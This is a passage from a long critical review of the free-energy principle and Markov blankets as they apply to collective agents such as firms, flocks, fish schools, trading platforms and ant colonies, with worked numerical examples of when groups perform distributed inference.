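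The next step in the original argument for the principle is Friston's free energy lemma. According to this lemma, the internal states encode a belief about the outside, and internal and active states change so as to reduce the free energy of this belief, which then equals the exact posterior. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples in which no such belief exists, and show that where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the posterior. So even if a firm's behaviour fitted the equations, its supposed belief about the market could be very inaccurate.

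Some later versions add an assumption about the circulating part of the flow (the part with Q). Combined with the restriction on direct influence, this stops the sensory states from acting directly on the internal ones. The firm would find out about its orders only through its own deliveries. Later versions also attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues treat this as a different proposal that their counterexamples don't refute. But the most likely internal state can be calculated from the blanket alone, so an outsider who watched the order desk and the loading bay could work out the firm's "belief" without opening the ledger. It is then unclear why we should credit the belief to the firm's interior.

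Biehl and colleagues leave open whether proponents can repair the argument. They also exempt models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy, so an economist could still fit an active-inference model to a firm. The critique applies to the claim that a boundary and a steady state are enough to make the firm an agent that minimizes free energy.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examine how often the conditions hold in some of the simplest systems that could meet them, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. They find the blanket and the required restrictions on circulating flow together only in a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that qualify also lack the asymmetry between perception and action expected of living things. Societies often have this asymmetry. A small country, for example, has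 to respond to the world price of oil but has almost no effect on it.

Aguilera and colleagues also argue that proponents often misinterpret an average. The mathematics describes the average change in a system over all the occasions on which its blanket is in a given state, but proponents have often treated this as the change in the system's average state. Suppose a firm adds 10 pallets to its stock in the first week of a high price and loses 2 in the second, and high prices always last two weeks. Its average change at a high price is a gain of 4 pallets a week, though it never gains 4 in any actual week. To predict the firm's stock, we need to know how long the price has been high, which the average leaves out. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to evolution, where a population's behaviour may maximize fitness on average, but knowing this doesn't help much to predict what one animal will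 do next.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) reply to the critics in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They acknowledge an ambiguity in earlier accounts of how a system's most likely state changes, but argue that the critics misread how surprise and free energy behave near their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He thinks the state-based version is unsuited to certain simple systems, and conjectures that a path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power.

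Other defenders have worked out when a steady state must have a blanket. Beck and Ramstead cite *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), by Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, as part of this work. But Beck and Ramstead agree that systems whose inside and outside interact only through a boundary do not, in general, have a blanket in their steady state, which is the same failure as in the ledger example. A proponent who wants to apply the principle to societies therefore has good reason to prefer the version based on paths.

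### Paths instead of steady states

In the path-integral version, the blanket condition has the familiar form but applies to whole histories. The subscript τ marks an entire path:

p(η_τ, μ_τ | b_τ) = p(η_τ | b_τ) p(μ_τ | b_τ)

This solves the problem with the ledger. Someone who knows the orders for both weeks learns nothing more about demand from the firm's record of one week's orders. The condition holds whenever the inside and outside do not directly influence each other and the random disturbances to the inside, the outside and the blanket are independent. It does not require a steady state, so a growing firm or a nation during a revolution can have a blanket.

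Treating the disturbances as independent assumes a lot about a society. A heatwave, an epidemic or a change in the law affects a firm's staff and its customers at the same time. If the researcher leaves such an event out of the blanket, the staff's behaviour will carry information about the customers that the order book doesn't.

Histories are also much harder to compare than states. If orders are either high or low each week, there are 1,024 possible histories of ten weeks. A single firm would need almost 20,000 years to produce 100 separate examples of each. A researcher who assumes a simple model of how past orders matter needs far less data, but the result then depends on that assumption. Researchers could also pool the records of many similar firms, but this is harder with nations because no nation is a close copy of another.

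Dropping the steady state also leaves a gap in the theory of agency. Ramstead and colleagues describe the generative model as just an interpretation of the steady-state probabilities, where the probable states are the ones typical of that kind of creature. If a society has no steady state, something else has to determine what it expects and prefers. In Beck and Ramstead's version, the researcher specifies how the boundary should behave and derives the most general dynamics that would produce it. To apply this to France in 1789, a historian would have to decide in advance which changes France could undergo and still be France.

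Finally, a path runs through a fixed set of variables. Although this version of the mathematics does not require constant probabilities, the island's telephone cable would still be a problem for it because the cable created a new variable.

### Finding blankets in data

If almost everything has a Markov blanket, the useful question is which blankets to pay attention to. Beck and Ramstead concede that one must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" to answer it. They add a principle of parsimony, under which the best boundaries give the simplest description of the whole system.

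Beck and Ramstead's algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time. It labels each element at each moment as part of the environment, an object's boundary or the object's interior. It also estimates a few large-scale variables for each part, using a model in which the interior and environment variables can't affect each other directly. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the large-scale variables until neither changes much. Since different starting points can lead to different answers, they run it at least ten times and keep the run whose model best accounts for the data. This amounts to choosing the run with the lowest free energy, but that is the free energy of the researcher's model, not of the object.

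The algorithm was tested on a burning fuse because critics had argued that a flame can't have a Markov blanket when its material keeps changing. The test used 200 simulated flames, with fuel, oxygen and temperature recorded at 200 places along the fuse. In the best runs, the algorithm labelled the moving flame as the object and the zones just ahead of it and behind it as its boundary. This is encouraging for groups with a high turnover of members. If the elements of a firm are its posts rather than the people who fill them, the firm can replace its entire staff and remain one object.

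However, the flame's interior variable was a poor guide to where the flame was. It mostly followed the release of heat, while the environment variable followed the flame's position. An object can therefore have a well-placed boundary even if its internal states are not the best record of what an observer wants to know.

Other tests show how much the interpretation depends on the researcher. In a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that knock against each other, the algorithm often labelled the swinging balls as the object. In other runs it labelled the stationary balls as a boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both labellings are sensible. In the Lorenz system, where a single point moves chaotically between two regions, the algorithm labelled the point as object in one region, environment in the other, and boundary in between. Beck and Ramstead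 suggest that this could represent one object changing its identity. A country that alternated between elected and military governments might produce the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that one regime was the other's environment.

In their simulation of a cell, the algorithm gave the membrane a new object label after it grew rotating arms. It might likewise label a society that industrialized as one object and then another, without determining whether it was the same society. Overlapping membership would also be a problem, because an element has only one label at a time. The nurse could belong to the hospital on Monday and the church on Sunday, but not to both while she decides whether to strike. Immigrants are easier to represent, because an element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the environment to the interior. But babies don't pass through the boundary of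 the nation they are born into, so a researcher would probably have to label places or posts instead of people.

None of these tests uses social data, and a search found no later application to a human group. Beck and Ramstead warn that the present algorithm isn't reliable for prediction, because it treats everything nonlinear as noise and loses track of the boundaries once the data stop. They also deny that its labels have any metaphysical significance, and value them for prediction and compression. The branches of a large retail chain might be the nearest social equivalent of 200 fuses, since they follow similar rules, trade in different towns and keep the same kind of records. If the algorithm drew its boundaries around the branches without being given their locations, this would be evidence that a branch is a useful unit of description, but it would not yet show that a branch acts on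 a model that its staff don't have.

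## Whether simulated groups have a model of their own

Nobody can look up a shop assistant's generative model, so it is hard to say what a branch of a retail chain believes beyond what its staff believe. In a simulation, the programmer has written every member's model, so researchers can test whether the group behaves as if it had a different model, and whether it acts on that model. For several years, proponents of nested agents made their claim without this kind of test. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) noted that there was little work on whether the claim was true in general, or even in one specific system.

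### Neighbours who copy one another

Heins and colleagues built a network of agents that matches a spin glass, which is a physicist's model of a magnet made of many small units that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. The rules are easier to follow if we imagine a street where each household flies a red or a white flag. A household looks at its neighbours' flags and assumes that they all reflect one hidden state, the mood of the street, which is also either red or white. Let σ be +1 for a red flag and −1 for a white one, and z the mood. A household with no prior leaning then believes that the mood is red with probability

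P(z = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2γ Σσⱼ))

where the sum runs over the neighbours' flags, and γ, the precision, is how reliable the household takes each flag to be. With γ = 0.5, two red neighbours give a probability of 0.88, while one red and one white give 0.5. The household then chooses its own flag at random with that probability, so in effect it displays its belief. This counts as active inference because each agent has an overriding preference for its own signal to match the hidden state. But the street has no mood. Nothing lies behind the flags except other households following the same rule.

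If the households take turns, the street settles into a steady state in which the probability of each arrangement of flags is

p(σ) ∝ exp(γ Σσᵢσⱼ)

with the sum over pairs of neighbours. Arrangements with more matching neighbours are therefore more common. This is the distribution of a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that can perform inference. One fixes some of its units to match the data and lets the others vary, and the others then sample from the posterior given those data.

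Suppose households A, B and C live in a row, and A always flies a red flag. B will fly red 73 per cent of the time and C 61 per cent. These frequencies are the exact posterior probabilities under a model in which neighbouring flags tend to match, although C can't see A's flag and no household has a model of the whole street. The frequencies still equal the posterior probabilities if households trust some neighbours more than others, as long as the trust between any two is mutual. The model is a Boltzmann machine with one unit per household, and the weight between two units is then twice the precision that the two households assign to each other.

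This is a very clear case of distributed inference, but it doesn't support the group-agent claim, because the street as a whole doesn't choose actions. Heins and colleagues write that the higher level "is not an active inference agent" and describe it as a passive agent that only estimates hidden states. They say their result conflicts with the view that systems consist of active-inference agents at every level, and cite *Answering Schrödinger's question* and *Variational ecology* among the works that present this view.

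Even the distributed inference depends on conditions that people rarely meet, such as households taking turns. At γ = 0.5, two neighbours who take turns fly the same flag 73 per cent of the time, as the group-level model predicts. If they both change flags at the same moment, each responds to what the other was flying before, and they match only half the time, which is no better than chance. The street still has a steady state, but it corresponds to a more complicated energy function than the one each household's choices seem to reduce.

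The equivalence also requires agents to trust each other equally. It therefore doesn't cover an apprentice and a master, since the apprentice usually gives the master more attention than the master gives back. Equal trust also keeps the network in thermodynamic equilibrium, where every change happens as often as its reverse. Heins and colleagues note that natural systems, especially biological ones, often violate this condition. The free-energy principle is meant to describe systems that stay out of equilibrium, so the exact result comes from a case unlike the ones its proponents care about most.

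The equivalence also requires each household to treat all its neighbours' flags as signs of a single hidden state. People usually have separate ideas about what each of their neighbours thinks. The agents in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin and colleagues, 2022) have separate beliefs of this kind, so the proof does not apply to them. Heins and colleagues leave open whether some other group-level inference still occurs when these conditions fail.

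### A committee fitted as one player

Waade and colleagues point out that the spin-glass network has no direct relation to an environment. In their own study, they give a group both an environment and a boundary. The group plays a three-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms win with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The group has 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, all active-inference agents that already know these odds.

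On each round, a "sensory" agent passes the latest outcome to the members, each member votes for an arm, and an "active" agent chooses each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. Waade and colleagues then ignore what they know about the group's inner workings and fit a standard active-inference model to its record of outcomes and choices, as a psychologist would for a human player.

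They estimate one parameter, the action precision α, which measures how consistently an agent chooses the option it considers best. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always chooses that option. To test the method, they first simulated single agents with known values of α. The estimates were good up to a value of 1. Above that, the estimates tended to be near 2 or 4 regardless of the true value, because an agent that almost always picks the best option can't become noticeably more consistent. The experiments therefore used values between 0 and 1 for the group members.

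In the first experiment, all members had the same precision, and the group's fitted precision matched it. Waade and colleagues expected this. Choosing an arm in proportion to the votes is the same as following one voter picked at random, so a group of identical voters must behave like any one of them. The result therefore confirms that the method works but is not new evidence about groups.

In the second, the members differed in precision. The group's precision rose with the members' average, but less than proportionally. Waade and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the way they generated the values put more members below the average than above it, and partly because differences between highly consistent members barely affect behaviour. The second reason alone can produce the effect. Suppose an agent favours the good arm over each of the others by a factor of 100^α. An agent with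 α = 1 picks it 98 per cent of the time, and one with α = 0 a third of the time. A group with equal numbers of both picks it 66 per cent of the time. A single agent with an α of 0.29 would do the same, although the members' average α is 0.5.

In the third experiment, the active agent always chose the arm with the most votes. The group's precision now rose much more steeply than the members', especially in large groups, and soon reached the range where the method can't measure it. It rose because individual mistakes cancel out. If each member picks the good arm half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the most popular arm is the good one 59 per cent of the time in a group of 4 (with ties broken at random) and more than 99 per cent of the time in a group of 100. The counting rule makes the group consistent even though no member is, and Waade and colleagues produced this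 consistency without changing any member's model.

In the fourth, the members wanted different outcomes, so their votes conflicted and the group's precision fell far below their own. From the outside, the group looked like one undecided person, even though each member was decided.

Other descriptions also fit. Waade and colleagues didn't compare rival models of the group, and they note that an agent with no preferences behaves the same as one with very low precision. The group in the fourth experiment could therefore be a careless player who wants to win, a more careful player who hardly minds losing, or several players with opposing aims. Fitting α requires assuming that the group is a single player with a model of the standard form, so the fit can't be evidence for that assumption.

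Waade and colleagues put each agent in its role by hand, so the boundary was not a finding either. It also has little effect in this task, because the members already know the odds and each choice alone determines which arm the group plays next. The latest outcome therefore gives nobody a reason to vote differently, and disconnecting the sensory agent should leave the group's choices unchanged. A group agent has to act on an estimate of its surroundings, and this task can't show whether the group does. The outcomes would matter if the members had to learn the odds, which Waade and colleagues propose as an extension.

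The study also casts doubt on the claim that a nested system's free energy is the sum of the free energies at all its scales. Waade and colleagues, who include Friston, agree that one can add up the members' free energies, but they call it "an outstanding question" whether the total equals the group's free energy under a model of its own.

### A flock that scatters

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025, revised January 2026) look for a boundary that forms while the simulation runs. Their 100 birds fill a 10 × 10 grid, and each faces one of four directions. Each bird is an active-inference agent that observes its eight nearest neighbours and tends to match their headings, avoid collisions and stay with the group. The birds start facing random directions, and large groups gradually come to face the same way.

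To find the boundary, Maisto and colleagues link two birds if they face the same way at some point during a chosen period, and make the link stronger the more often this happens. A standard method for dividing a network in two then gives each bird a score (its entry in the Fiedler vector), with strongly linked birds getting similar scores. Birds with clearly positive scores are inside the flock, those with clearly negative scores are outside, and those with scores near zero form the Markov blanket. A blanket bird counts as active if its links to the inside are stronger, and as sensory if its links to the outside are stronger.

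For example, suppose five birds are in a row, with links of equal strength between neighbours. Their scores are 0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37 and −0.60, so the middle bird is the blanket. The first two birds are the flock and the last two are its surroundings, or the other way round, because we can reverse all the signs.

This is a reasonable way to find clusters, but Maisto and colleagues do not report checking whether the blanket birds make the inside and the outside independent. Two birds can face the same way without influencing each other. The cutoff is also relative. The blanket is typically the 10 to 20 per cent of birds with scores closest to zero, so the method would find one even among birds facing in random directions.

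Maisto and colleagues then add a predator, which appears at a random place for one step at a time, first at step 5, before a large flock has formed, and again at step 35, after one has. Birds that sense it become stressed and turn in random directions, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. They ran the simulation 500 times, for 60 steps each, and discarded 32 runs in which the first alarm hadn't died down before the second began. The birds' alignment kept rising briefly after the predator's first appearance before it fell, but it fell sooner after the second, although the stress spread in the same way both times. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock.

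Another possible explanation is that a flock has more order to lose. With four directions, two birds face the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so if one bird of a pair turns at random, the probability that the pair matches falls to 0.25. That is a drop of 0.05 if 30 per cent of pairs matched before the predator arrived, but 0.55 if 80 per cent did. The same alarm then reduces alignment eleven times as much, which could easily hide the birds' continuing tendency to line up. It is also odd to regard scattering as the action of a group agent, because it breaks up the flock, even though it may well save individual birds by confusing the predator.

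The paper's main result concerns what the birds' headings reveal about where the predator was. Synergistic information is information that two sources give together but neither gives alone. If X₁ and X₂ are the headings of two birds and Y is the predator's location, the definition that Maisto and colleagues use works out as

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max[I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)]

where I is the information that the headings provide about the location. Suppose two birds face the same way whenever the predator is in the north and opposite ways whenever it is in the south, and each bird by itself is equally likely to face either way. One bird's heading then tells us nothing about the predator, but the two headings together tell us where it is. If north and south are equally likely, the synergy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

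Maisto and colleagues divided the grid into four quadrants and calculated the synergy about the predator's quadrant for all 4,950 pairs of birds, using 1,000 runs. They compared the results with 500 shuffles of the predator's position. This comparison is necessary because even with 1,000 runs, chance alone would produce an apparent synergy of roughly 0.02 nats. A single bird's heading gave no detectable information about the predator's quadrant. After the second predator, pairs of birds gave detectable information when they were one, three or five squares apart, but not seven. After the first predator, the effect was significant only for adjacent birds. Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock has implicit collective knowledge beyond that of individual birds.

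The rules of the simulation suggest a simpler reading. A flock can face in any of four directions, so one bird's heading can't show where the predator was. But the predator makes nearby birds turn at random, so if two birds face different ways, it was probably near one of them. Once a large flock has formed, even distant birds usually face the same way, so a difference between their headings is informative too. On this reading, the synergy is real, but it is an after-effect of the birds' alarm.

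The comparison also understates the information individual birds have, because it uses only their headings. A bird that has sensed the predator has a separate stress state that registers the danger. Extracting the synergy also required statistical analysis of 1,000 runs, and Maisto and colleagues don't show that the flock's later movements depend on it.

They interpret their results fairly modestly. In the revised version, they write that no single bird has an explicit model of the flock's behaviour or of its interaction with the environment, and that the flock's model is implicitly distributed across the birds and their interactions. The flock therefore *is* a model rather than *having* one, which puts it near the thin end of the continuum that Seth and colleagues proposed. Heins adds that such studies find signs of joint computation but don't identify a group-level generative model, so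 there is no specific model to test.

### Fish whose speeds point to the dark

Heins's own study of simulated golden shiners does include such a model, which infers the darkness gradient from differences in speed. The simulation follows work by Berdahl and colleagues (2013) on how schools find shade that their members can't locate individually. Heins ran it 64 times for each school size of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 fish.

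The schools do find dark areas together. On average, they experienced about 1.3 times the darkness of a reference field, and this ratio rose by 0.085 each time the school doubled in size. When Heins scored the same paths against an unrelated pattern of light, both effects almost disappeared. The benefit of size was also weaker when the fish no longer aligned with or moved towards their neighbours. It remains uncertain whether this success involves the inference that Heins describes.

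The school's average cosines of 0.97 at 64 fish and 0.54 at 256 correspond to errors of about 14 and 57 degrees. The average cosines for separate patches of the school stay between 0.76 and 0.96 at all sizes, so the larger error at 256 fish seems to come from combining the patch estimates.

This is a problem for the idea that a school steers by its combined posterior, because the largest schools are good at finding the dark even though their supposed belief about it is poor. Heins can partly explain this, because steering in the proposed model also depends on the school's current direction.

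The patch estimates become overconfident at 32 fish, where the average ratio of squared error to the posterior's variance first exceeds 1. The ratio stops growing after 128 fish, and in a wider set of simulated environments it was between 1.6 and 2.3 at 256 fish.

The combined estimate does much worse. In a version for 64 fish that used only current speeds, the ratio was about 16, and the region that should have contained the true gradient 95 per cent of the time did so 47 per cent of the time. One reason is that the patches overlap, so the calculation counts 41 per cent of its fish more than once. When Heins assigned each fish to a single patch, the ratio fell to about 10 and the coverage rose to 53 per cent. An agent that acted on this posterior would therefore be far too confident, even when heading roughly the right way.

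For the shuffled control, in 16 runs with 64 fish, Heins exchanged the recorded speeds after the fish had swum and left their paths unchanged. This cut the school's cosine to about 0.01. The control shows that an observer needs to know which fish swam at which speed to estimate the gradient, but it can't show that the school's movement carries out the estimation. That would need the correspondence test that Heins proposes but has not yet run.

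Heins connected the posterior with action by predicting the school's next heading from the estimated gradient and its previous direction of motion. The alignment between predicted and actual movement averaged about 0.59, measured against a shuffled baseline, and was strongest in small schools. Heins also fitted a straight line relating the schools' success at finding the dark to how well the predicted headings matched the true gradient, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in success across the seven school sizes.

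Both figures are probably somewhat too favourable. Heins compared 20 versions of the model, fitted the steering parameters and the straight line on half of the runs, and chose the best version by its score on the other half. The alignment and the fit of the line made up 60 per cent of that score, and the published figures come from the same runs used to choose the version. If the versions' scores differed only by chance, the best one would typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Heins acknowledges that the figures include this selection step, and says that fresh simulations with the chosen model held fixed would provide an independent test.

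The study supports a weak form of the distributed-inference claim, in which an observer can carry out the inference from the members' states alone. The group-agent claim requires more. Heins doesn't test whether the school has a Markov blanket, and a calculation in the paper shows only that, under certain assumptions, choosing a course by expected free energy would give a steering rule of the same form.

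### How far these groups are from a society

A single system has to meet all the conditions for a group agent, so a proponent can't make the case by combining a street's model, a committee's boundary and the behaviour of a school of fish.

The simulated groups are also much simpler than any society. Their membership is fixed during a run, so nobody migrates, dies or belongs to two groups at once. Members choose between two flags, three arms or four headings, and cannot invent other options. They mostly follow the same rules and want the same things. When Waade and colleagues let members want different things, the group's behaviour became less consistent, which suggests that a real society would be harder to describe as one agent than a group of like-minded players.

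The majority-rule experiment may be the most relevant to human institutions, since many of them vote. It suggests that an institution's procedures can make it more consistent than the people in it. However, Waade and colleagues attribute the effect to the law of large numbers, so it would also occur in groups whose members didn't use active inference. The effect also depends on members making their mistakes independently, and in the simulation they never see each other's votes. Real committee members talk before they vote, read the same reports and form factions. If the 100 members in the earlier calculation belonged to four equal factions that each voted as a block, the most popular arm would be the good one only 59 per cent of the time, the same as in a committee of four.

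Waade and colleagues suggest extensions that would make their group more like a society. Members could influence each other through a network, infer whether others were cooperating or competing, or pass on distorted information about the environment. One could also let the boundary form on its own, as Maisto and colleagues try to do, instead of assigning each member a role. Unlike in the group that played the bandit, members of such a group might not keep the same roles long enough for the group to have a model.

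## How to tell a discovery from a redescription

A researcher with enough freedom can assign a belief to almost any group. To show that the group's own behaviour updates that belief, the researcher has to compare what the members do with what a single reasoner would do. Heins describes a way to do this in an appendix to the fish study.

### Fixing the group's belief in advance

Let s be the detailed state of all the members, y the evidence that reaches them, and F the way they actually respond to it. C is a coarse-graining that turns the members' states into a group-level belief, and B is the rule by which that belief should change. The group passes the test if

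C(F_y(s)) ≈ B_y(C(s))

On the left, the members respond to the evidence, and the researcher then works out the group's belief. On the right, the researcher works out the group's belief first, then updates it without looking at the members again. Heins requires the two results to agree within a stated tolerance and over a stated range of conditions, for different starting states and inputs, and after disturbances. If chance affects the members' behaviour, the results need to agree only in distribution.

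For example, suppose the town council with the river gauge has two members, Clara and Dev, who each update by Bayes' rule. As before, the gauge reads high with probability 0.9 if a flood is coming and 0.2 if not. A researcher proposes that the council's belief is the average of its members' beliefs. The table compares a divided council, whose members start from different beliefs, with a united one, whose members start from the same belief.

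| Council | Beliefs before | Average before | Beliefs after a high reading | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.333 and 0.818 | 0.576 |
| United | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.659 and 0.659 | 0.659 |

Both councils start with an average of 0.3 and receive the same evidence, but they end with different averages. No rule B can produce both results, because B starts with the same average and evidence each time. The average is therefore not the state of a single Bayesian agent.

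If the researcher hadn't fixed B in advance, they could easily explain this away. A high reading should multiply the odds of a flood by 4.5, but they could say that the divided council trusts its gauge less and multiplies the odds by only 3.17. After a second high reading, the figure would have to be 3.42. Some figure will always fit, so finding one is not evidence that the council has a belief.

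The researcher might choose a different C, such as the geometric mean of the members' odds. Clara's odds are 1/9 and Dev's are 1, so the geometric mean is 1/3, or a probability of 0.25. After the high reading, their odds are 1/2 and 9/2, and the geometric mean is 3/2, or a probability of 0.6. Updating the group's odds directly gives the same answer, since 1/3 × 4.5 = 3/2. This works for any pair of starting beliefs, because the reading multiplies both members' odds by the same number.

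However, it would work equally well for two strangers in different countries who read the same gauge online. Dev's belief alone also passes, if we call it the council's belief. So does a coarse-graining that makes every council certain of a flood, because Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty. Passing the test therefore shows only that a belief of this kind would be consistent with the members' behaviour. A researcher still needs evidence that the proposed belief affects what the council does.

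### Evidence that only some members have

The geometric mean fails if only Clara sees the high reading. Her odds rise to 1/2 while Dev's stay at 1, so the council's probability is 0.41. A single reasoner who started at a probability of 0.25 and saw the reading would reach 0.6.

This matters for societies because most information reaches only some people. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich argues that a fully Bayesian group often has to update correctly on private information as well as on what everyone learns. According to a summary by the Paris School of Economics, the weights members may have in the geometric average depend on which kinds of information the group must handle. In the example, each member has a weight of one half. Raising both weights to one would give Clara's private reading its full effect, but it would count twice any reading that both members saw.

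The right way to combine beliefs therefore depends on how people formed them. *Bayesian group belief* derives a simple multiplicative rule for members whose information is independent. Suppose Clara and Dev both start at 0.1. Clara sees the high reading and moves to 0.33. Dev sees a separate warning sign, which is three times as likely before a flood, and moves to 0.25. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds by 4.5 and by 3, which gives a probability of 0.6.

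That is higher than either member's belief. If their decisions regularly followed the combined figure, that would be good evidence of distributed inference, as with Ada and Bo's mushrooms. The inference would still be real even if an ordinary conversation explained how they did it.

### Traders who copy one another

People rarely report their beliefs as probabilities, but online trading platforms record choices that may reveal those beliefs. On eToro, users can set money aside to copy another user's trades automatically. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) propose in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* that users decide whom to follow by a simple rule called social sampling.

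A user first picks a trader to consider, with a probability proportional to that trader's number of followers. If the trader made money on the latest day, the user accepts with probability η, and if not, with probability 1 − η. A user who rejects one trader picks again until one is acceptable. The probability of ending up with trader j is then

P(j) = pⱼLⱼ / ΣpₖLₖ

where p is the number of followers and L is either η or 1 − η, depending on the latest result. This is Bayes' rule with popularity in the role of the prior.

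Suppose one trader profits on a fraction η of days, and every other trader profits on half of them. If a very large population starts evenly divided among the traders and follows this rule every day, each trader's share of the followers equals the probability that this trader is the best, given all the results so far, even though no user calculates it or looks back further than a day. The population passes Heins's test with C as the traders' shares of followers and B as Bayes' rule. These shares are also the belief with the lowest free energy under this model, although Krafft and colleagues do not present their work as a test of the free-energy principle.

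Krafft and colleagues examined a year of decisions by 57,455 users. Traders who were doing well tended to gain followers, and popular traders gained more. A statistical model in which popularity and the latest day's performance could reinforce each other explained 37 per cent of the variation in new followers. A version without this interaction explained 27 per cent, and a model based only on performance over 30 days explained less than 1 per cent. The best-fitting η was 0.51, and 95 per cent of users had a lower chance of making money on a given day. This is consistent with interpreting η as the best trader's success rate, although they tried only ten values of η.

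An earlier preprint, *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016), compared social sampling with five alternative rules. Social sampling fitted the data better than all of them, and fitted best when users responded to popularity in direct proportion, as the link with Bayes' rule requires. The results were similar in a second year of data, though a rule that used popularity alone was more competitive there. The second year was not entirely new to the researchers, who had explored the whole dataset before dividing it and changed the model at least once afterwards.

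These comparisons concern how individuals choose. The evidence is much weaker for the group-level prediction that traders' popularity should track the probability calculated from their full records. The correlation was 0.03 across all traders and 0.17 among those with at least one follower, so the calculated probability accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the latter group's popularity. Taking logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values raised the second correlation to 0.43.

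A low correlation is unsurprising if η is only 0.51, because traders' records are then very weak evidence of who is best. Under the probabilities Krafft and colleagues calculated, a trader who made money on 60 of 100 days should have only about 1.2 times as many followers as one who made money on 50. Some traders have no followers, so something other than this inference must explain much of the variation in popularity.

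The study modestly supports the distributed-inference claim. It doesn't support the group-agent claim, because it doesn't identify a boundary around the users or show that they act together on a shared estimate. Krafft and colleagues also acknowledge that all their evidence is about overall trends, so individual users may follow quite different rules.

### Whether the traders had anything to infer

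Later data from the same platform are less favourable. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) studied 164,634 traders from April to October 2013. The correlation between a trader's popularity and recent performance averaged only 0.11. Users seemed to choose mainly by popularity. The trades they copied lost 0.61 per cent on average, against 0.07 per cent for the trades they made themselves.

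People can lose money while updating correctly on a bad model, so the losses don't rule out collective inference. A more serious problem is that past performance didn't predict future performance. If no trader is reliably better than the rest, the population's popularity ranking estimates differences in skill that don't exist, just as the households with red and white flags estimated a street mood that didn't exist.

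Joseph and colleagues also built an individual-level model. Each simulated user copies traders up to a limit, replaces them at a given rate, and chooses replacements by popularity and performance. Nothing in the model represents a collective belief. The model produced an average loss of 0.17 per cent, compared with 0.11 per cent among the real users who copied others. The correlation between popularity and performance was 0.05 in the model and 0.11 in the real data.

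The model by Joseph and colleagues and social sampling make different predictions about popularity. Under social sampling, a trader with twice as many followers as another is twice as likely to attract the next user, if their latest results are equally good. In Joseph and colleagues' model, each additional follower multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the advantage of popularity grows faster. Researchers could compare the two models on the same decisions.

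Joseph and colleagues also found that some users often change whom they copy, while others rarely do. This makes it hard to treat popularity as the population's belief. Suppose Ruth has 60 followers and Sam has 40, and both made money today. If all 100 followers reconsider by social sampling, we should expect Ruth to end up with 60. If only Ruth's followers reconsider, 36 should choose her again and 24 should move to Sam, giving him 64. The outcomes differ even though the starting popularity and the evidence are the same, as happened with the two councils that had the same average. Popularity can serve as the group's state only if each trader's followers include a similar share of people who often reconsider.

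### Ants that explore one at a time

An ant colony is a better candidate for a collective agent than the users of a website. Worker ants depend on the queen to pass on their genes, so natural selection can favour colonies whose workers search well together, whereas no comparable process selects populations of traders for good collective judgement. *Optimal foraging and the information theory of gambling* uses the idea of selection on colonies to model ants' movements as a way of gathering resources for the colony in an uncertain environment.

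In *The Bayesian superorganism* (2020), Hunt, Franks and Baddeley tested whether rock ants use chemical traces as a shared memory of where their nest-mates have been. They reanalysed the tracks of 36 ants from three colonies. Each ant had explored a 90 by 90 centimetre arena alone for 45 minutes. The experimenters cleaned the arena after every ant in one condition, and in the other let the traces of up to six successive ants from the same colony build up.

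To score a colony's progress, Hunt and colleagues combined the tracks of its first two ants, then its first three, and so on. They compared each combination with a target map of where all 36 ants had spent their time. Colonies approached the target faster when the traces remained (p = 0.016), although ants in the two conditions walked about the same distance. Colonies in both conditions did better than simulated ants without memory, which they made by joining random one-second pieces of the real ants' movements.

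They also describe the traces as a Bayesian model of the arena. Each location starts with a count of one, and every visit adds one to it. If there are three locations and an ant has visited only one of them, twice, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 as probabilities. The simulated ant's attraction to a location is the location's quality squared, divided by this probability. If all three locations are equally good, each unvisited one is three times as attractive as the visited one. In simulations, this rule covered the arena faster than the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps no record of earlier visits. This does not establish that real ants follow either method.

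The cleaning experiment is still useful because it intervenes on something the colony shares. It somewhat supports the distributed-inference claim, since ants that never met in the arena seem to have divided up the search through marks on its floor. But a rule of avoiding nest-mates' footprints would explain the same result, and Hunt and colleagues didn't compare their Bayesian account with a simpler version of that rule. The experiment provides little evidence for or against the group-agent claim, because the ants explored separately and the colony never had to act on what they had found.

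The target map is another weakness. The arena was empty, so nothing in it determined where the ants should have looked. The map came from the ants' own tracks, including those under test, so a colony could approach it faster without having learned anything about the arena. The sample is also smaller than it seems. The main test compared 15 scores from each condition, but these came from only three colonies, and each score included the tracks used for the previous one. If each colony counted as one result, all three would favour the uncleaned arena by chance one time in eight. Hunt and colleagues call their findings initial evidence, and suggest identifying the chemicals and testing them directly.

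### What would make the group-level description useful

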